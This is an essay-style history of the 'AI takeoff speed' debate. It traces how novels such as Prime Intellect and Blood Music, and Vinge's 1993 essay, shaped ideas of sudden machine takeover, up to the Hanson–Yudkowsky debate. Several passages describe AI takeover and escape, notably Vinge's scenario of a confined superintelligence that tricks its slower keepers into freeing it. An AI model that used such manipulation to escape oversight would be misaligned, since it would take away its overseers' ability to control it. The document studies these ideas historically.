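
Ever since Lawrence switched it on, Prime Intellect has puzzled over the Correlation Effect. It has several theories but no way to choose between them. Lawrence borrows the laboratory's test results and holds them up to its camera. In less than a minute it has a new physics and knows how to move matter without touching it. Even in this novel, the machine needs data as well as thought. It also needs a little practice. It makes a briefcase appear in mid-air but forgets to hold it up, and the briefcase crashes back onto the table.

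Prime Intellect then explores the neighbourhood and finds a hospital, where a 106-year-old woman called Caroline is dying of a morphine overdose. It squeezes her heart from a distance, then removes the morphine molecule by molecule. It removes her tumours too, but her body still differs from the nurses' in ways it can't explain, because it hasn't yet realised that she is old. To find out what is wrong, it decides to become more powerful and copies its circuits into one of the rejected silicon crystals in its building.

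| Step | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Building the original machine | Eleven months and four days |
| Working out the new physics | Less than a minute |
| Removing the morphine from Caroline | Three minutes |
| Filling the first silicon block with circuits | Nearly fifteen minutes |
| Checking the block | Five minutes |
| Making every radioactive atom on Earth harmless | Not stated, but finished the same day |
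| Making billions of copies of itself | Apparently one night |
| Rebuilding the whole universe | Not stated, but later |

The block is a metre long and nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. If every later round had also taken twenty minutes and multiplied the total by ten, Prime Intellect would have grown a billionfold in three hours, well within a single night.

This differs somewhat from the process Good described, in which each machine designs a better one. Williams says the block is only an extension of the existing design, and that Lawrence would have done the same with another hundred million processors. Prime Intellect also gains control before it grows. While still running on the company's hardware, it can move a general to another building against his will.

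Some of the details don't work even with the invented physics. The block weighs twelve kilograms and uses nearly a megawatt. Williams says this would melt it in a fraction of a second, but it would take about half a minute. Prime Intellect would still need its miraculous cooling, but the mistake is a reminder that Williams included these numbers to impress readers.

The general, Mitchell, tells his colleagues that Prime Intellect "makes Colossus look like a pocket calculator". He is discussing whether anybody can still turn it off, so he probably means the computer in Jones's novel and the film made from it, though he could mean the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War, which was also called Colossus. If he means the fictional one, the line is a small piece of direct evidence that the writer of this takeover story knew of an earlier one. The comparison with the fictional computer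 is fair either way. Colossus rules by threatening to use nuclear weapons, while Prime Intellect gets rid of them, so when Mitchell's colleague orders a nuclear strike on the building, there are no working warheads left anywhere.

Lawrence had a chance to prevent all this. While Prime Intellect is exploring, he realises that tripping the circuit breakers in the basement would probably still stop it. He has several minutes to act, unlike Brown's Dwar Ev, who was too slow to reach his switch, but he can't bring himself to do it because he loves what he has made. Centuries later he tells Caroline that he would have shut it down if he had suspected what was coming. She doesn't believe him, and the earlier chapter suggests she is right.

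Lawrence fails to stop Prime Intellect, which eventually grows to the size of the universe. In an event called the Change, it replaces ordinary matter with a more efficient record of whatever people need, and gives everyone immortality and nearly anything they ask for. Williams has Lawrence explain that Prime Intellect made the life on hundreds of other worlds "inactive", because aliens might one day do to humans what humans had just done to them.

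Much of the speed comes from the needs of the story. In Williams's first outline, from 1982, it took a couple of thousand years to get from the first faster-than-light signals to control of the universe. He says he "compressed things a bit" when he wrote the book, though he knew of no new evidence that it could happen in a day.

### Eight years in a drawer

Williams wrote the novel in 1994 and showed it to a few friends, but it didn't reach the public until 2002, when it appeared on Kuro5hin, a discussion website popular with programmers. The paperback's blurb gives the date as January 2003. Williams says he never tried very hard to publish it, partly because he disagreed with its gloomy view of technology, but another writer, Henrik Ingo, says Williams made numerous attempts to find a publisher. By either account, the book had no public readership in the 1990s, so it can't have shaped that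 decade's debate.

The debate about runaway AI also influenced how Williams discussed his own novel. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay that accompanies the online novel, he calls the machine a "Seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a program built to improve itself. He criticises Lawrence for giving it no "supergoals", meaning lasting aims that should govern a machine's smaller ones. He says other people developed these ideas after he wrote the book. He also says they coined the word Singularity after 1994, but Vinge was already using it in the 1980s.

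The novel's later reception was respectable for a free book by an unknown author. Slashdot, a technology news site, featured it on its front page on 21 February 2003, according to Know Your Meme's *The Metamorphosis of the Prime Intellect*. By that April, Williams estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people had read it, and readers had sent him $750 in tips, according to an encyclopaedia article on the novel, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. The article also mentions a 2004 review in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a magazine for computer security specialists. The reviewer thought the book flawed but ranked it among the more important works of fiction about the Singularity.

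The novel's readers include Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who put it on the list of recommended books on his website. The recommendation shows that he liked the book, but not that he believes an AI could take over in an afternoon.

### How far a signal can get

As far as anyone knows, information can't travel faster than light. That sets a minimum time for taking control of anything, because a mind can't respond to events before it learns of them.

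| Distance | Time for light to cross it | Time for a message and a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Earth to Neptune | About 4 hours | About 8 hours |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the galaxy | About 100,000 years | About 200,000 years |

The speed of light therefore puts almost no limit on a takeover of the Earth. A plot that takes thirteen hours, like Clarke's, leaves time for hundreds of thousands of exchanges with the far side of the world. A takeover of the solar system could just about fit into a day if the machines were already in place. Beyond the solar system, a fast takeover is impossible. If the Blight could not travel faster than light, the children who escape could grow old before it reached more than a handful of stars.

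Vinge and Williams both avoid the light-speed limit by inventing new physics. In Vinge's galaxy, the laws of nature vary with distance from the centre. The Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine can be much more intelligent than a person. Further out is the Beyond, where ships and messages can travel faster than light, and then the Transcend, where superintelligences live. The Blight can spread quickly only outside the Slow Zone, and the device that defeats it extends that zone outwards. The zones also explain why a novel set tens of thousands of years in the future still has ordinary people in it.

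Williams removes the limit entirely. He says he realised in 1982 that he would have to assume a universe that allowed what he wanted to depict, so he made the universe a big computer that a clever enough machine could reprogram. In an excerpt from his unfinished sequel, included in *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Prime Intellect's main processors occupy a lattice of silicon cubes more than 600,000 kilometres across, twelve million light years from the Milky Way. Williams correctly describes the galaxy as looking about as big from there as the Moon does from Earth. An ordinary message home would take twelve million years, but Prime Intellect explains that distance is meaningless to it.

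The light-speed limit also creates a problem that neither novel has to deal with. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would experience the 0.07 seconds a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth as about 19 hours. It would probably have to divide itself into separate minds that made their own decisions, and it would have to trust them. With light-speed signals, Prime Intellect's billions of copies could agree about everything only if they all stayed very close together or hardly ever changed their minds.

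In his essay on the Singularity, Williams says a very intelligent AI might find powers people had overlooked, but it couldn't use powers that don't exist. He thinks a real Singularity would probably level off far below Prime Intellect's level, with machines that still made mistakes.

### Assemblers and the heat they make

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a way to control matter without magic. His assemblers would be machines the size of large molecules that could build things, including other assemblers, by putting atoms where they were wanted. Bear's story came out three years before the book, so he can't have got his cells from it, although Drexler had already published a technical paper on molecular engineering in 1981.

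Drexler imagined a single replicator, floating in a bottle of chemicals, that takes a thousand seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". He meant the example to show both the speed of such growth and its limits. Elsewhere in the book he warned that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days, a danger he called "gray goo".

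Robert Freitas, a researcher on medical uses of nanotechnology, tested this in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). The title refers to self-copying machines that feed on living things and eat the world's ecosystems. Freitas assumed that taking apart and rebuilding a kilogram of living matter would use about 100 megajoules, nearly all of which would end up as heat, so replicators would have to work slowly to stay inconspicuous. If they warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C, which he took to be near the point where people would notice at once, they would need about 20 months to finish.

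The living things on Earth have a dry mass of about 10^15 kilograms, so converting all of them would release roughly 10^23 joules. That would average about a hundred times the power humanity uses if it were spread over 20 months, or about ten times the sunlight the Earth absorbs if it were released in one day.

Freitas's result means that a fast version would be easy to detect, though it is sometimes taken to mean that one is impossible. Even 10^23 joules would heat the atmosphere by only about 20°C if all of it stayed in the air, which would be dreadful but wouldn't stop a machine built to survive it. Detection helps only if a defence is ready, so Freitas recommended constant monitoring and preparation. Replicators that needed a day would leave much less time to act on the warning than replicators that needed 20 months.

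A more basic doubt is whether anyone could build such assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that atoms are too sticky and too crowded for mechanical fingers to place one by one. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but cells do it in water, use a limited set of chemical reactions, and have to find food. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that even advanced molecular manufacturing wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, since factories with fixed equipment would be simpler and more efficient. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

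That is a good reply to worries about a factory accident, but a weaker one to the stories, where a mind makes replicators on purpose. A hostile superintelligence might accept an inefficient design if the design could spread. It would still need a first working assembler, which people or ordinary machines would have to make.

### What takes six hours

The most startling time scale in this literature is in the title of a research paper, *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who were researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper works out how a civilisation could send machines to every galaxy it could ever reach. Oxford University's *Silence in the sky* explains that they started from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent aliens seem likely to exist but there is no sign of them. If spreading between galaxies is fairly easy,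 the puzzle gets worse, because the missing aliens could have come from millions of other galaxies as well as this one.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, automated machines take the planet Mercury apart and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The first collectors power the mining of material for more collectors, so the work speeds up. They estimate that dismantling the planet would take about 31 years, with most of the material coming in the last four. The collectors then power launchers that fire small self-copying probes at distant galaxies. The probes could reach more than a hundred million galaxies at half the speed of light, and about four billion at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

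The six hours measure the energy needed for the launches, which would equal the Sun's entire output over that time. This is about 8 × 10^30 joules, or roughly 13 billion years of humanity's present energy use, but the Sun has billions of years of fuel left. The six hours don't include the decades of construction or the journeys, which would take up to billions of years.

This is about as close as known physics comes to Prime Intellect. Within a human lifetime, a civilisation could start filling the reachable universe, but the last probes would take far longer than the Earth has existed to arrive. Control could still pass suddenly. Once probes had left at 99 per cent of the speed of light, nobody could do much about them except send a radio message, which they might not obey. Even if a rival launched slightly faster probes a century later, those would take thousands of years to catch up.

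## How the stories entered the Singularity discussion, 1983 to 2001

Vinge, a novelist who also taught at San Diego State University, wrote fiction about sudden takeovers and turned the idea into an argument during the 1980s and 1990s. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said that the term had occurred to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He had reasoned that if anyone built a mind equal to a human's, things would very soon be very different. People would no longer supply the creative drive behind progress, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

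Vinge wrote a column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine that he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The column compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought it already troubled a number of science fiction writers, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He wrote that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold technology back enough for readers to understand the world. The passage that introduces the word "singularity" gives no figure for how long the change would take.

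So fiction was part of the idea from the start, through a problem of how to write stories rather than through a plot. When Jayme Lynn Blaschke asked Vinge in an interview whether the concept owed more to his fiction or his mathematics, Vinge said he couldn't tell which had influenced it more.

Science fiction readers picked up the word "Singularity" early. In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in 1989, a character explains the Singularity and credits Vinge. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was mocking it as an illness whose victims found genetic engineering obsolete and microelectronics boring.

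### The argument of 1993

Vinge set out his full case in "The Coming Technological Singularity", which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter. In the original, available online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicts that the technology to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, and says he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

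He names four ways it could happen. Someone might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might wake up. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on improvements in computer hardware, which had been steady for decades.

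The argument for speed starts from Good, whom Vinge quotes at length. Once minds greater than human drive progress, it will go much faster and produce still greater minds in even less time. Vinge himself adds that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests every change by whether creatures live or die. People can try out "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at far higher speed would bring another change as large.

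This is a better reason to expect a large change than a fast one. People have been able to imagine consequences for at least tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time their tools changed very slowly. A simulation is also limited by the knowledge that goes into it. Even Williams's Prime Intellect needs the laboratory's test results to choose between its theories.

The essay's time scales also differ widely. Vinge says that developments people once expected to be a million years away will probably happen in the next century, a 10,000-fold speed-up. In the next sentence, he cites Bear's "Blood Music" for major changes "in a matter of hours". Fitting a million years into six hours would be a speed-up of about 1.5 billion-fold.

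The most quoted phrase, "a month or two (or a day or two)", comes from Vinge's question about what happens that long after the Singularity arrives, so it isn't quite a forecast of how long a takeoff would last. He offers only analogies, such as the rise of humankind among the animals, and says that the Post-Human era will have begun. This implies that people would lose their place within days or months, but he doesn't explain how.

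Vinge comes closest to explaining a takeover when he rejects Drexler's suggestion that people could confine a superintelligence and use its results safely. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. If this took three years of the prisoner's time, the masters would have about 95 seconds to notice anything.

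But the masters have to read the advice and act on it, and they can take their time. If they took a week over every answer, you would wait about 19,000 years for each one. Vinge thought a mind that was merely fast would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, so patient masters might outlast it. His case is stronger for what he calls strong superhumanity, a mind that is better as well as faster. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of its thoughts would add up to one human insight.

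Vinge was also fairly open about how he could be wrong. Most participants at a workshop in August 1992 thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do much more than people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap would take about 15 years and the larger one about 50. Vinge thought that in the second case hardware might stop improving before it closed the gap, because nobody would be able to automate the design work, and the Singularity might never come.

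### The stories in the reference list

Ten of the essay's 32 numbered references are to works of fiction.

| Work | What Vinge uses it for |
|---|---|
| Olaf Stapledon, *Star Maker* (1937) | Writers could once put such fantasies millions of years ahead |
| Isaac Asimov, "Runaround" (1942) | Building rules into a machine's mind |
| Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die" (1962) | The old dream of linking brains to computers |
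| Frank Herbert, *Dune* (1965) | Laws against thinking machines |
| Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | Growing awareness of what was coming |
| Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) | Growing awareness, and brain links |
| Larry Niven, "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) | The tedium of an immortal mind that never grows |
| Vinge, "True Names" (1981) | A machine mind on weak hardware, and therefore slow |
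| Greg Bear, "Blood Music" (1983) | Growing awareness, and major changes within hours |
| Michael Swanwick, *Vacuum Flowers* (1987) | A network that wakes up, as a nightmare |

The list does not mention Colossus, Skynet or a telephone exchange, so the most famous takeover stories are absent from the most influential essay on the subject.

Some of these citations are good evidence. Stories are the right thing to cite for Vinge's claim that awareness of the coming change spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, because the claim is about what people were imagining. But two of his four references for it are to his own work, so the awareness may not have spread very far.

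The citation for speed is different because it accompanies a claim about what would happen in the world, and a story can't be evidence for that. Vinge uses the story only as an illustration, saying that Bear "paints a picture", and his argument would be just as strong without it. However, this is the only place in the essay where he mentions hours, so a reader who thought Vinge expected the world to change in an afternoon got that impression from "Blood Music".

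Bear's novel isn't a very good illustration of Vinge's argument. Vinge expects speed because machines can run simulations faster than brains, but Bear's thinkers are living cells, and they take weeks to absorb North America. Vinge doesn't cite a closer example from his own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published the year before, in which the Blight's last steps take minutes and seconds.

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* goes a bit far in comparing Vinge's use of Bear to a prophet supporting his warnings with scripture, because believers think scripture is true and Vinge treats the story as fiction. The article has a better point when it complains that science fiction writers tend not to show how a machine mind comes into being. Vinge doesn't show it in his essay either. The researchers are as surprised as anyone, and one of them protests, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

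### Yudkowsky and "True Names"

Among Vinge's readers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" online in 1996. He began with the familiar observation that computer speeds double about every two years. Suppose that, in about 2035, computers match human researchers and take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take only one year by the calendar, and the doubling after that takes six months. The times add up to

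2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

at which point the speed is infinite.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 times the original |
| Second | 1 year | 4 times |
| Third | 6 months | 8 times |
| Tenth | 34 hours | About a thousand times |
| Twentieth | 2 minutes | About a million times |

This is the growth equation with a return on ability of 2, the one case that reaches infinity at a definite date. The table shows where the growth stops being believable. In the twentieth round, the machines have two minutes to design, manufacture and install computers twice as fast as the ones they run on, and that time halves to one minute in the next round.

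In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the assumption behind the series on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without shortening the doubling time of computer hardware to match, and that no one would expect twice as many chip researchers next year to halve that time. Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this feedback loop had produced steady doubling for years rather than an explosion.

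Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying he had meant the series as an introduction to positive feedback. He wrote that it "does not describe a plausible situation", partly because nothing guarantees that the doublings would continue. But he thought the real process would probably be faster, because the calculation left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

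His own figures varied widely. In a comment on Vinge's work that summer, he divided the Singularity into two stages. The first, in which slightly superhuman minds disrupt society, could last a generation. The second begins when a program that can improve itself takes off, and "can take a fraction of a second". But in September he wrote that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a superhuman researcher within five years, and the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

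The shortest figure, a tenth of a second, is implausible for the hardware of the time. The fastest computer of 1998 could do about a trillion calculations a second, or about a hundred billion in that time. A brain does that many in a thousandth of a second, by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's estimate. Yudkowsky was probably thinking of much faster machines, but even they would have to test each new version of themselves before relying on it.

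At the end of the 1998 comment, Yudkowsky recalled the moment when he read "True Names" and "learned how I would be spending the rest of my life". The story helped to recruit one of the most influential people in the debate. His account is much stronger evidence than Sara Turing's memory of *Erewhon* or a reporter's account of Berners-Lee, because he was describing his own experience and wrote it down within a few years.

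It is less clear that Yudkowsky got the idea of a sudden takeoff from the plot. The Mailman grows for about ten years, and the characters who expand within minutes are people. In a post from the same discussion, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky sorted Vinge's fiction by its route to the Singularity. He put "True Names" under intelligence enhancement, which he expected to have "a relatively long takeoff time", and said that Vinge's readers meet pure AI minds only in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The nonfiction in the book he read, the 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, may also have influenced him. It includes a note by Vinge about the point where extrapolation breaks down, and Yudkowsky began his own essay with a passage from that note.

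Other readers took different things from the same story. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) wrote that many internet veterans named the story as a major influence on their ideas about privacy and anonymity. Vinge told him that the story came from an evening in the late 1970s when a stranger on the university's computer started typing messages to him. Neither would reveal who he was, and Vinge finally signed off by claiming to be a personality simulator.

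On the Extropians list, people sometimes knew Vinge's stories better than his essay. In October 1997 a member complained that he remembered nothing in the essay about the web becoming intelligent, or about "Powers", which he took to be pure science fiction. He was right about the Powers, which are the superintelligences in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. List members had borrowed the name for their own speculations. But the essay does include a network becoming intelligent as one of its four routes to superhuman intelligence. Clemmensen (1997) agreed in *Re: Singularity* that Vinge's work was older than the web and recommended "True Names" instead. The same week, Finney (1997) reported in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* that some people traced the whole concept to "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence.

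Fiction also contributed an argument to Yudkowsky's 1998 comment. He warned against giving an AI a fixed goal such as "Serve humans", because the machine might count robots as humans, or extermination as service. He credited two science fiction writers, Greg Egan and Asimov, for this point. He didn't name the stories, but in one of Asimov's from 1974, two robots decide that they deserve to be called human more than people do. People credit fiction with a specific step in an argument less often than they recall being inspired by it, and this credit concerns the control of AI rather than its speed.

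At the time, Yudkowsky concluded from this that an AI should have no imposed goals at all, because a superintelligence would work out what was truly good. He said that if he had to choose between humanity and the Singularity, he would side with the Singularity. By June 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he had partly changed his mind and wanted designers to make an AI's goals friendly to people before it became too powerful to correct. He already regarded all this as fact about the future, and had written in 1998 that Vinge "noticed" the Singularity rather than invented it.

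### The 1998 symposium

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes how he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, published the results with Vinge's replies, and then opened the discussion to everyone on the Extropians list for two weeks. He invited Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec, but none of them was among the thirteen people who wrote comments. Three of the thirteen were science fiction novelists. A shortened reprint under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) credits eight authors and leaves out both Yudkowsky and the novelist Gregory Benford.

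This was the first organised dispute about speed. Max More, a philosopher who had co-founded the Extropian movement, questioned two assumptions he found in Vinge. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. The other was that everything would then change "within hours or days or, at most, a few weeks". The first is about takeoff, but the second has more to do with takeover because it is about what a superintelligence could do to the world.

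More answered the first by observing that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet human scientists had not managed to make themselves much smarter. A faster mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, made a similar point about hardware. If programmers could model a small insect's intelligence today, he wrote, computers with a million times the speed and memory would only let them simulate many insects very fast.

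More found the second assumption even less likely. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, partners and physical equipment, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations it depended on for these. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with change taking years or decades.

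Vinge had never quite said that everything would change in hours. In his essay, only Bear's story describes change that fast. The passage More quotes about "the blink of an eye" ends just before the sentence that cites Bear, so he had certainly seen that sentence. He may have been summarising "a day or two" loosely. But the timing in Bear's short story seems to have become part of the position that Vinge's critics thought they were arguing against.

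In his own comment, Hanson asked readers to imagine an engineer who repeatedly makes himself one per cent smarter. If every step is equally hard, he finishes each one sooner than the last, and his intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable things early, and factory workers gain less and less from practice. For decades, computers had made engineers far more capable, yet chips had not improved any faster, because the design problems had also become harder.

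A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first one per cent takes a month.

| Each new step takes | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount of work | 50 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| One per cent more work than the last | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months |
| Two per cent more work than the last | 100 months | 200 months | 390 months |

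In the first case the engineer reaches infinity after 101 months. In the last case he improves by about the same amount each month forever. The difference comes entirely from a change of two percentage points in how fast the work gets harder, and nobody in 1998 could measure that rate for minds.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), written that June, Hanson had used the history of economic growth to argue that the world might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about another century and a half. He thought the main constraint was how much people were willing to invest.

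Benford, a physicist as well as a novelist, made the shortest objection. He argued that any singularity in an equation disappears if one adds "a simple resistive term", and that the real world always has one. In the simplest equation for a swing, well-timed pushes would make it go higher without limit if there were no friction, but even a little friction limits its height. For Benford, friction included breakdowns, power failures and the anger of the people left behind. Friction rules out infinite growth, but knowing that it exists isn't enough to predict how high the swing will go.

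Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote one of the best-known books on superintelligence, distinguished three claims that people might be arguing about: that change would be very rapid, that superintelligence would arrive, and that what came next would be impossible to predict. He noted that any of them could be true without the others. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology could still change important things very quickly, especially if one counts the experiences of the new minds among them. But it would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, as it might if it could rearrange matter at will. He thought nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring fast progress but no singularity, because people would still have to design everything.

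Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, asked whether one group could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. He pointed out that technologies spread, since new inventions were reaching ordinary users faster than before and scientists published most of their findings. As knowledge grows, a project also needs specialists in more fields, so a small group can't easily lead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

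A technology would give its first owner control only if nothing could counter it, including hiding, and if the owner could detect and prevent every rival project and was willing to face desperate counter-attacks. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, since the United States couldn't keep other countries from building them. In most takeover stories the question doesn't arise, because there is only one machine or any second one joins it. Sandberg's argument is weak because a superintelligence might itself do the work of all those specialists, and he says little about how large a group of people would have to be if it did.

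The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would want to be in charge. He noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth without competing for the same things.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge replied to each commentator. He told Benford that the new minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on the people left behind. He told More that he expected the transition to be "superfast", but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. The only reason he gave for expecting speed was his argument from 1993, that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than their brains could.

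Vinge put more effort into describing how he might be wrong. He proposed, half as a joke, a law that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each thousandfold increase in computer speed would then add only the same fixed amount to what computers could do, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. He suggested watching how people built very large systems. He would bet on his law if they kept designing them step by step, but he thought a Singularity was probably on the way if the systems began to seem more like animals, which nobody fully designs or predicts.

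That was a rather good forecast of how AI would develop. The most capable systems of the 2020s came from training, and their makers can't fully explain what the systems do.

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), posted on the second day of the open discussion, Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean the future was "unknowable", but said that timing was now the central issue. He asked why, if progress depended on the speed of thinking, it had sped up so much over the past hundred thousand years, when brains ran at the same speed, and so little in the past century, when machines became enormously faster. Finney replied that computers still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking, and that the effect might show once they did most of it. Hanson thought that even then the economy would take about two years to double, which would be astonishingly fast but still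 far longer than a day or two.

Vinge didn't take up the challenge. On 16 September Hanson gave in, writing "Uncle", and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by a singularity only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would come but wasn't willing to defend them. That is slightly harsh, because Vinge had offered one reason and had always called his scenarios speculation. Still, the best-known advocate of a very fast transition hadn't improved on his original argument for it in five years.

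Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which each expert sees the Singularity in the language of his own profession. The economist expects a fast but understandable change, like earlier revolutions. The science fiction writers, who have watched the government mismanage the space programme, are sure that only a few people will enter the Singularity, that others will obstruct them, and that a lack of infrastructure will defeat the superintelligent.

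### Where "hard takeoff" came from

People on the Extropians list imagined extreme speeds before they had a settled word for them. In *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) replied to John K. Clark, a list member who had described "a minute or two" after the Singularity as a geological age.

The earliest known uses of the takeoff vocabulary come from the symposium. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) shows that the thirteen comments were online by 17 August. In his comment, Hanson wrote that Vinge expected rapid acceleration instead of a "soft take-off" that lasted "about a century". He put both phrases in quotation marks in a passage full of Vinge's expressions, so Vinge had probably used them earlier. *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (Hanson, 1998) shows that Vinge's replies, which use both "soft take-off" and "hard take-off", were online by 2 September. The "hard take-off"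 comes at the end of his "grim little story", in which two countries race to build a superintelligence and take bigger and bigger risks as the race nears its final hours.

In the open discussion, Vinge used the terms to classify the possible outcomes as no Singularity, a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. He thought betting was foolish, but ranked a "very hard takeoff", through networks of many small computers, as the most likely. He ranked the failure of large software projects second. He didn't say how long either kind of takeoff would last.

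The economist W. W. Rostow had already used the metaphor in 1956, when he wrote about the "take-off" of industrial economies, which he thought took two or three decades. Economists also spoke of hard and soft landings. Either usage might have suggested the phrase, but nobody in the 1998 exchange credits either one.

Yudkowsky soon adopted it. In 2000 he started another mailing list, SL4, for people who already took such ideas for granted, and in *Creating Friendly AI* he used "hard takeoff" for a rise to superintelligence within hours or days. As a precaution, he proposed that an AI should notice when it was improving unusually fast and wait for its programmers to catch up. In a 2004 comment on the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, imagined people looking back on "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed".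 The same blog's *Better word than "singularity"*, which drew comments in 2008, describes hard and soft takeoff as the regular terms among people who studied the subject.

The terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" changed meaning between 1998 and 2005. The soft takeoff that Hanson mentioned in 1998 lasted about a century. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, and a hard takeoff as one that takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious warning signs. A three-month transition would fit neither definition. In a 2008 interview, later published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that most of his friends thought a hundred-hour takeoff terribly unlikely. He found the idea very scary and said that, "reasoning by analogy", he didn't think it as implausible as they did.

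Later accounts sometimes trace the idea to more famous fiction. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, daveshap writes that Yudkowsky coined "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s, and that Skynet and *The Terminator* clearly inspired it. That exact phrase may have a separate origin, but Vinge was already distinguishing hard from soft takeoffs in 1998. In his 2005 talk, he listed books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a novel by Charles Stross as examples of soft takeoff, but only "Blood Music" as an example of hard takeoff.

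## The argument over takeoff speed, 2008 to 2026

In 1998 Hanson gave up trying to get Vinge to defend a takeoff lasting days. Yudkowsky was more willing to argue, and from November 2008 he and Hanson debated for weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages. "Foom" is an informal word for a very fast takeoff by a single system.

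### Engelbart's tools

Hanson began with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them to make still better tools. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

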